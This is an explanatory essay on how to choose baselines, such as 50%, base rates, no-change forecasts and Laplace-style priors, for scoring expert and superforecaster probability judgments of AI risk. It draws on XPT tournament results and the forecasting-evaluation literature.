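# Choosing a baseline for scoring expert and superforecaster judgments of AI risk

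## What it means for a risk estimate to carry information

An AI risk estimate is a probability that AI will cause a specified harm by a specified date. Researchers can't calculate this probability by counting past AI catastrophes, so most estimates are judgments elicited from people in surveys, panels or forecasting tournaments. Researchers often ask domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject but not necessarily a record of accurate forecasts. Sometimes they ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

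Experts and superforecasters disagree widely about AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants from both groups. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the institute rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For years after 2030, which were too distant to wait for the outcome, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median probability that AI will cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the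 medians were 2.13% and 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over the four months of argument.

The two extinction medians differ by a factor of eight, and anyone planning around one of them needs to know whether either is more than a guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives some reason for doubt: participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk. This pattern could reflect a consistent and correct view of how fragile civilisation is, but it would also appear if part of each estimate came from a general disposition towards alarm or calm, with little knowledge of AI behind it.

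### Why an error score needs a comparison

We can measure a forecast's error by checking it against the outcome, but the error has no meaning by itself. Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness.

The same person, with the same knowledge, would score very differently on easy and hard questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it took no special expertise to see that Pakistan and North Korea posed greater proliferation risks than Ireland or Iceland. A test made up of such easy questions would make everyone look skilled, while one made up of questions like who will be president of the United States in 25 years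 would make everyone look ignorant.

A baseline is a simple forecast, made by a stated rule, for the same questions that the people answered. The rule might be to forecast 50% every time, to use the frequency of similar events in the past, or to assume that a trend will continue. Easy questions are easy for the baseline too, so the evaluator accounts for difficulty by looking at the difference between the two scores.

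### Brier and log scores

Researchers in this field mostly use two scores. One is the Brier score, (p − y)², which is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the system passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

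The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast that a system will pass scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it passes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it fails. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way.

Both scores are proper: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only the honest report achieves that best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and trace the log score to Good (1952).

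Scoring forecasts by the plain gap |p − y|, where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, rewards people for misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a gap of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest when they report 100%. Under the Brier score, the same person expects 0.21 from an honest 70% and 0.30 from a false 100%, so they do better by being honest. For AI risk, the plain gap would lead everyone who believes the chance is below 50% to report zero, so the superforecaster at 0.38% and the expert at 3% would give the same answer.

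An evaluator who requires a proper score still has to choose which one to use. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice matters most for rare events. The XPT medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. If the catastrophe happened, their Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.9998 and 0.993, while their log scores would be 9.2 and 5.7. The log scores differ more because they reflect the ratio between the two forecasts, and the experts' probability was 35 times higher. But under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. An evaluator should therefore name the score before seeing any outcomes.

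### What goes into the score

An average Brier score mixes several things, and it is possible to separate them. Take n questions and group them by the probability that the forecaster gave. In group j there are nⱼ questions, all with the stated probability zⱼ, and the event happened in a share fⱼ of them. Across all the questions it happened in a share ȳ. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

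where

- miscalibration = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − zⱼ)²
- discrimination = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is zero if events given 80% happen 80% of the time and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Discrimination is larger the more the observed frequency differs between groups of questions given different probabilities. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is highest when half the events happen and close to zero when almost none do. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this three-part split from the Brier score to every strictly proper score, including the log score.

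Good calibration does not prove knowledge, though people often treat it as proof. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a counterexample, which can be illustrated with a hundred questions. In fifty of them the event has a 90% chance, and in the other fifty it has a 10% chance, so about half the events happen. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of question apart, and answers 90% or 10% accordingly, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is due entirely to discrimination.

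The uncertainty term is also the score of a forecaster who gives the overall frequency ȳ every time. Other forecasters beat that constant forecast only when their discrimination exceeds their miscalibration, so a forecaster can have real information and still lose. Something like this happened with rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) scored several methods, including the 52-member ensemble of weather simulations run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

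| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model fitted to past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| Observed frequency of rain, every day | 0.244 | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble did worse than a constant forecast, but its probabilities tended to be higher on the days when rain fell, and after a statistical correction the same simulations did better than the constant. However, the constant was a demanding baseline, because it was the frequency of rain on those same 86 days, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Also, the method that Dimitriadis and colleagues use can never give a negative figure for discrimination, so even random numbers would usually show a little of it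 in a sample this small.

Small samples are a worse problem for AI forecasts. The classical split of a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty requires several forecasts with the same stated probability. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that when every probability is different, the discrimination and uncertainty terms cancel and miscalibration equals the whole score. Evaluators can pool similar probabilities into bins, but at Niamey the choice between nine, ten and eleven bins drastically changed the results. Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with a fixed procedure that fits the observed frequencies, requiring only that the fitted values never fall as the stated probability rises. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it cannot make up for a shortage of questions.

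### Accuracy, skill and added information

The claim that experts or superforecasters are "good at" forecasting AI can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Saying that a risk estimate carries information may mean that the forecaster is accurate, with a low average error. A low average error is easy to achieve on rare events. Suppose that 2 out of 100 possible events happen and a forecaster gave each one a 10% chance. The average Brier score is 0.026, much better than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But forecasting 0% for every event would have scored even better, at 0.020.

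Or they may mean that the forecaster beats a baseline. This claim is stronger, but it is incomplete until the speaker names the baseline, since the forecaster in the last example easily beats 50% and loses to "it won't happen". Beating a baseline also doesn't show why the forecaster won. Suppose a trend rule gives 99% to fifty events and 1% to fifty others, when the true frequencies are 90% and 10%. The rule scores about 0.098. A forecaster who copies it but softens every answer to 90% or 10% scores 0.090 and wins. That forecaster has a useful sense of how far to trust trends, but knows nothing about any particular question beyond what was already in the rule. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove more generally that rescaling a set of forecasts can repair their calibration but cannot add information to them.

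The remaining claim is that the forecaster has information missing from the baseline. This is true if someone who already had the baseline could predict better after also seeing the forecaster's judgments. The Niamey ensemble suggests how this can be true even when a forecast scores worse than the baseline.

A reader who must rely on a single number needs to know whether the experts' estimate is more accurate than the baseline. But baselines are easy to compute, and a reader who has one can use it alongside the experts' estimate. That reader needs to know whether the experts add information the baseline lacks. An expert panel might therefore be worth consulting even if it scores worse than a trend line.

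An evaluator cannot establish any of the three from a single forecast. Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of forecasts with known outcomes, so a lone estimate of 3% has neither. The conclusions an evaluator can draw about judgments of AI risk therefore depend on which questions have resolved.

### Which AI questions can be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the 172 XPT questions as having known outcomes. The AI questions among them cover scores on three language-model benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. An evaluator can do everything described above with these questions, provided that the baseline uses only data available in 2022. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and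 domain experts were about equally accurate, and individual participants failed to beat two simple rules. The evidence on AI is limited, however, because the three benchmarks measure related abilities of the same kind of system. One surprise about language models would affect all three, so they amount to fewer than three independent tests.

Other questions resolve within about ten years of the forecast. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and includes labour force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that last event a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Evaluators can't score these forecasts yet, but they can already commit to a baseline and scoring rule, so that nobody can later pick the comparison that makes a favoured group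 look best.

The question about an AI catastrophe by 2030 will resolve on schedule, but the result may not be informative. If no catastrophe occurs, the medians of 0.01% and 0.35% will both have Brier scores that round to 0.0000, which will give little reason to prefer either group's forecast.

An early catastrophe could resolve some of the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2100, but a "no" has to wait until the end of the century, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Even at the end of the century, survival would provide very little evidence about which group was right, because a single civilisation has a 97% chance of surviving a 3% risk and a 99.6% chance of surviving a 0.38% risk. If a hundred independent civilisations faced those risks, the chances that all of them survived would be about 5% and 68%, so a clean record would count noticeably against the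 higher estimate.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the design paper that preceded the tournament, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that bear most directly on existential risk take decades to resolve and the relevance of quicker ones is debatable. For the 2100 estimates, evaluators can currently score only substitutes: how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, and how accurate they were on nearer questions. The value of these scores as evidence about 2100 depends on a link between short-range and long-range accuracy. The institute plans to test for that link by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

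## Baselines that assume no knowledge

The simplest baselines use no data about the subject. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question has no reason to favour either answer, so they forecast 50%. This forecast is an uninformed prior, and its Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

If a question has more than two possible answers, the uninformed prior gives each an equal share, such as 25% for each of four. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all the answers. With n answers, equal shares score 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four answers and 0.80 for five. For two answers, this version gives 0.5 instead of 0.25 because it counts both the "yes" and the "no". The log score for equal shares is ln n. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare raw scores between questions with different numbers of answers.

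If the answer is a year or a quantity, the equivalent is a flat distribution, which gives the same probability to every value in a range. The analyst has to choose the range. In Cooke's Classical Model, a method for eliciting and scoring experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every percentile the experts gave, then extends it by 10% at each end (Calleo 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*).

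This range depends on who is on the panel. If the experts' percentiles for the date of an AI milestone run from 2035 to 2085, the range is 2030 to 2090, and the flat distribution gives a 33% chance that the milestone occurs by 2050. Adding an expert whose percentiles extend to 2135 widens the range to 2025 to 2145 and lowers the chance to 21%. Cooke's method uses the flat distribution to measure how narrow the experts' estimates are. The distribution is an awkward baseline for forecasts because nobody can set it until the experts have answered and the true value is known.

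The baseline also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a training run will cost between $1 million and $10 billion. A distribution that is flat over dollars gives about a 1% chance that it will cost less than $100 million, while one that is flat over powers of ten gives 50%.

### How the list of answers changes the baseline

Equal shares have the same problem, because they depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, could arrive by 2030, by 2050, later or never, and there are several reasonable ways to list these possibilities.

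| Answers on the list | Share for each | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030; 2031–2050; later or never | 1/3 | 33% | 67% |
| By 2030; 2031–2050; 2051–2100; after 2100; never | 1/5 | 20% | 40% |

Both lists cover every possibility, and someone who knows nothing about AI has no reason to prefer either. But the choice between them can determine whether a forecaster seems to have any skill. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2050. If AGI arrives by then, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than the first baseline's 0.11 but better than the second's 0.36. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 0.30, which is better than the first baseline's 0.44 but worse than the second's 0.16.

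The problem remains even if every question is yes-or-no. An evaluator who uses 50% for both "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2050" implies that AGI has no chance of arriving between 2031 and 2050. The best an evaluator can do is choose the list before the outcome is known and check whether the result holds under another reasonable list.

### Judgments that drift towards equal shares

The list of answers also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards equal shares for the listed answers. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

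Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, describe two of the experiments. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to elicit probabilities or do it for a living, estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall in each of five ranges. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one above it. The other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

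In the other experiment, MBA students estimated where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. They knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and the median student assigned equal probability to each range listed. The estimated chance of a close at 4,000 or below was therefore 25% when the list covered that outcome with one range and 75% when it used three. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%.

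These results allow a rough estimate of how much the list influenced each answer. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mix of the evidence for an event and a prior belief. If the prior belief is an equal share and has weight w, switching lists should change the answer by w times the change in the equal share. For the society's membership, the equal share rose by 60 percentage points and the median answer rose by 15, so w is 0.25.

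| Who answered | Subject | Equal shares under the two lists | Median answers | Weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Jakarta index | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1 |
| MBA students | NASDAQ | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.5 |
| Decision analysts | Society membership | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |

The weights are approximate because they come from comparing the medians of different people, but they fall as knowledge rises, as Fox and Clemen's explanation predicts.

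Wording can have the same effect without any list. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, the median student gave a 30% chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but a 15% chance that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, while the second suggests seven. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies from the 2003 paper with 603 Americans. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) reports that the effect held in most scenarios but was usually weaker. Of eleven effects, seven went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

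Survey designers can easily test how much an AI forecast depends on the dates offered by showing half the panel one list of dates and the other half another. If the two halves give very different probabilities of AGI by 2050, much of the answer came from the list, even if the panelists are experts.

### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Surveys that ask for the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, sometimes get a surprising number of answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this excess to open-ended questions, where people can give any number, and found that it disappeared when the question offered a scale with explicit options. Some people apparently say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

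A few such answers can badly distort an average. If eighteen people on a panel give a catastrophe a 1% chance and two say "fifty-fifty", the mean is 5.9%, although perhaps nobody believes the chance is above 1%. The median stays at 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians for rare events. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) instead examines how an analyst might redistribute the excess "fifty-fifty" answers across other probabilities.

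A simpler remedy is to ask people what they meant. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 respondents to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman expected "50%" to signal ignorance most often among people with little education or numeracy, so the problem may be smaller in expert panels. But an evaluator who finds a 50% in old survey data usually can't tell whether the respondent meant it as a forecast or didn't know.

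### Educated outsiders as a baseline

Another way to represent ignorance is to put the same questions to people who lack the relevant expertise. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes one such survey, conducted in October 2005 before a meeting about avian flu. Public health experts and technology experts estimated the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. The technology experts were educated outsiders on this question, much like the members of the public who answered the XPT's questions about AI.

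Using outsiders' average forecast as the baseline avoids the arbitrary choice of a list or range. It is often more demanding than 50%, since outsiders read the news and know that most alarming things don't happen. But the baseline depends on which outsiders the evaluator recruits, and they make errors too. If some of them say "fifty-fifty" about a rare catastrophe, the average will be far too high, and experts could beat it without special knowledge of the subject.

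### The random expert test

With Cooke's method, analysts can compare real experts with imaginary ones made by shuffling the real experts' answers. Before judging the questions of interest, the experts estimate quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

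Cooke's accuracy score is the p-value from a test of whether the true values fall into the bins at those rates, so higher is better. With N questions, and a share sₖ of the true values in bin k when the expected share is pₖ, the test statistic is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The analyst compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions. If the bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, T is zero and the score is 1. If they contain 5 each, T is 20.4 and the score is about 0.0001, because the expert's ranges were much too narrow.

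Experts on the same panel often score very differently. The random expert hypothesis is that these differences come from chance, such as a bad day or an unlucky set of questions. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) tested this hypothesis with 44 professional studies on subjects such as volcanoes, disease and airport safety. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 8 to 48 questions.

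For each question, Marti and colleagues randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, one answer each, so an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and someone else's answer to the second. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for each study and compared their scores with the real panel's. Shuffling keeps the same set of answers to each question but removes any consistency within one person's answers. If the differences between experts were due only to chance, the real panel would have a higher average score than a shuffled panel about half the time.

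In 16 of the 44 studies, the real panel had a higher average than more than 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce about two such studies. The real panels also tended to have a wider spread of scores, and their best experts tended to be better and their worst experts worse than those in the shuffled panels (p < 0.001 for each). A panel on nitrogen removal in Chesapeake Bay had a higher average than 99.7% of its shuffled versions, while a panel on terrorism had a higher average than only 23%.

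Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies. The real average exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages in 20 of them, compared with the 2.45 expected if the random expert hypothesis were true in every study. Cooke et al. estimate that the hypothesis may be true in about a fifth of the studies.

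So experts do differ by more than chance, but this is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem, because some of them are consistently bad. Cooke and colleagues found that shuffling reproduced the very low scores even less well than the very high ones, and that about three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. A panel could therefore show large, persistent differences even if its best member were no better than a simple rule.

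Calleo shows that when the true answers to several questions share a common cause, a single surprise can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected about 5%. A shared surprise could also look like persistent skill. If AI progress is faster than expected, someone who always guesses high will do well on every benchmark question, and shuffling will make this look like a stable ability when it may be one lucky guess.

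An evaluator could run the same shuffling test on AI forecasts scored with the Brier score, but would have to compare the spread of scores, or the best and worst forecasters, rather than the panel's average. Shuffling cannot alter that average because each forecast contributes to it separately.

### What beating 50% shows

How easy it is to beat 50% depends on how rare the events are. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability p, below 50%, to every event in a set, and a share f of the events happen. The average Brier score is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which is below 0.25 whenever

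f < (0.5 + p)/2

A forecaster can therefore beat 50% by calling every event unlikely, as long as few enough of them happen. Always answering 10% works if fewer than 30% of the events happen, even though the forecaster could be wrong about the frequency by a factor of nearly three and unable to tell one event from another. On a large set of events, always giving the XPT experts' median for extinction, 3%, would beat 50% if fewer than 26.5% of them happened. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, the threshold is about 25%.

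On a set of rare events, losing to a 50% baseline is more informative than beating it, because losing means the forecaster gave high probabilities to many things that didn't happen.

The 50% baseline is also harder to beat when about half the events happen. No constant answer can then score much below 0.25, so to do clearly better a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Question writers can aim for an even split with AI benchmarks by asking whether a score will pass a threshold that seems about as likely as not. They can't do this with catastrophes, so a useful baseline for catastrophes has to reflect how rare they are.

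## Base rates and the assumption of no change

The usual way to allow for an event's rarity is to use its base rate, the share of past cases in which it happened. The set of cases is called the reference class. To use a base rate as a baseline, an evaluator chooses a reference class, counts the events in it, converts the count to a probability over the question's time span, and uses that probability as the forecast for every question of that kind.

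The conversion takes one formula. If an event has a chance f of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate how yearly risk compounds with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. The calculation also works in reverse, so 12% over 25 years is equivalent to about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years. It assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI, but a baseline only has to be simple and fixed in advance.

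The choice of reference class usually affects a base rate more than the arithmetic does. Tetlock and colleagues' 1988 list of possible nuclear powers had 21 candidates, and three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the class is all of the world's 200 or so states, the same three events give a rate of 1.5%. The narrower class is the better match for questions about those candidates, because the list left out places like Iceland and Fiji. Similarly, if question writers ask only about AI milestones that people already think are plausible, the base rate should come from past milestones that people thought were plausible.

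### Base rates computed in hindsight

Both rates depend on what happened after 1988, so nobody could have used them then. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with base rates of this kind and acknowledged that knowing the outcomes gave the baseline an unfair advantage.

To calculate the size of the advantage, write the average Brier score for giving every event the same probability b as

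ȳ(1 − ȳ) + (b − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the share of the events that happen, and the squared term is the miscalibration, which is always zero for a base rate computed from the outcomes. Suppose past records suggested a rate of 30%, but only 12% of the events happened. The base rate available at the time scores 0.138, and the hindsight base rate scores 0.106. A forecaster who scores 0.12 beats the base rate available at the time but loses to the hindsight one, which nobody could have used when making forecasts.

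Losing to a base rate calculated with hindsight proves little about a forecaster's skill. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should calculate the base rate using only data from before the forecast date. The choice of reference class can also introduce hindsight. Someone who assembles a class of AI benchmarks in 2026 already knows which ones AI systems have passed, so it is safer to use a class defined before the forecasts.

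### The no-change forecast

As an event's base rate approaches zero, it becomes a forecast that the event will not happen. For a quantity, the equivalent forecast is that its present value will not change.

A forecast of no change is hard to beat when events are rare. If a share f of the events happen, always answering 0% has a Brier score of f, while the best possible constant answer scores f − f², a difference of only f². If 1% of the events happen, the scores are 0.0100 and 0.0099. The forecast is weaker when change is more common. In Tetlock and colleagues' questions about national borders, 9 of the 40 changes asked about happened within 25 years, so assuming no change scores 0.225 and the best constant answer scores 0.174.

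The no-change forecast is a strong baseline for slow variables, such as borders, but it can also be uninformative. If none of the events happen, it gets a perfect score, which forecasters can match only by answering 0% every time. For human extinction, it has been right every year so far and would stay right until the year of extinction, whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in fifty.

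A no-change forecast is also a poor baseline for quantities that keep growing. Spending on computing power for the largest AI training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, as Davidson notes in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A no-change forecast made in 2012 would have been more than a thousand times too low by 2018. Anyone who expected substantial growth would have beaten it, even with no idea how fast the growth would be.

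### Events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, a simple count gives it a base rate of 0%, however long the record is. Ten thousand years without a catastrophe should reassure us more than ten years without one, but the count is the same for both.

Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional remedy. Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p each year and that, before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is then 1/(n + 2), as if the record contained one extra year with the event and one extra year without it. The chance that it doesn't happen in any of the next m years is

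(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event does happen is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, which gives 70 years without an AI catastrophe as of 2026. The chance of one in the 74 years to 2100 is then 74/145, or 51%. If we instead count 10,000 years of human history, the chance is 74/10,075, or 0.7%. The XPT medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, fall between these figures.

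Both starting dates are open to objection. The absence of an AI catastrophe in the Bronze Age is not evidence about the risk from AI, and the AI systems of the 1960s were too weak to cause one, so perhaps the count should begin later. But starting in 2016 raises the chance to 87%. With a shorter record, the estimate depends less on evidence and more on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives the event a 50% chance in the first year.

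The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If one trial is a decade, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If one trial is a year, it is 11/21, or 52%. The paper recommends a formula that doesn't depend on this choice: after T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is t/(T + t). For an AI catastrophe counted from 1956, this gives 51.4% instead of 51.0%, because trial length makes little difference when the record contains many trials.

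Sevilla and Erdil's method also covers events that have happened a few times. If there have been S events in T years, and the record starts with the first of them, the chance of no more events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). They count three pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. The formula gives about an 11% chance of another by 2100, and so does the simple rate of three events in 1,861 years. With even a few past events, the choice of rule matters much less.

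For events that have never happened, Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high. Davidson notes that someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. He also gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. By Laplace's reasoning we might expect it to last about another month, but we know that most buildings last much longer. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version has the same fault, especially when the record is short but there is good reason to expect a long wait.

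Laplace's rule also implies that anything possible will happen eventually, because m/(n + m + 1) approaches 100% as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes the biologist's alternative, which leaves some probability that an unbroken pattern will never break.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the 50% with a lower figure, chosen by analogy with other technologies. The result is a "semi-informative prior", since it uses some general knowledge but nothing about how AI works or how capable it is. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n years without the event the chance in the next m years is

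m/(n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For any N, the event has an even chance of happening within the first N − 1 years. The formula uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate.

The table applies it to an event that has not happened yet and might happen by 2100.

| Chance in the first year | After 70 years without the event | After 10,000 years without it |
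|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 0.73% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 0.73% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 0.71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.67% |

The starting assumption changes the answer by a factor of eight when the record covers 70 years, but it hardly matters when the record covers 10,000.

Davidson's central first-year chance of 1 in 300 is for the arrival of AGI, not for a catastrophe, so the 17% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2100. It could serve as an upper limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe by then, but only if AI cannot cause one before reaching AGI. A baseline for catastrophe needs its own first-year chance, based on analogies chosen for catastrophe.

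Davidson used four reference classes to choose the figure for AGI.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300 or 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
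| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. The class Davidson considers most relevant has worse data. It includes only 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years, and leaves out the fields that failed. The limit of 1 in 130 depends on assuming that history contains two transformative developments.

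Using 1 in 300 and treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate rose to 8% when each trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and to 15% when it was a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. Both inputs were growing fast, so many more trials would take place by 2036. After combining these methods and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

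Davidson's treatment of early starting dates helps with the 10,000-year count. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson also weighted each year by its technological progress. The years before 1956 then amounted to only 139 modern ones, and the chance was 3.1%. Starting from 5000 BC, Laplace's rule gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without this weighting and 26% with it.

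### Objections to Davidson's method

Davidson's model gives AGI the same chance in every trial, but researchers build technology in stages, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. A comment under *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* similarly objects that the chance under Laplace's rule should rise as technology improves. Davidson addresses this objection by testing models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These models give much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple model's. For example, requiring 100 achievements changes the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. However, this comparison keeps the chance of success in the first century the same and assumes nothing about how many achievements remain.

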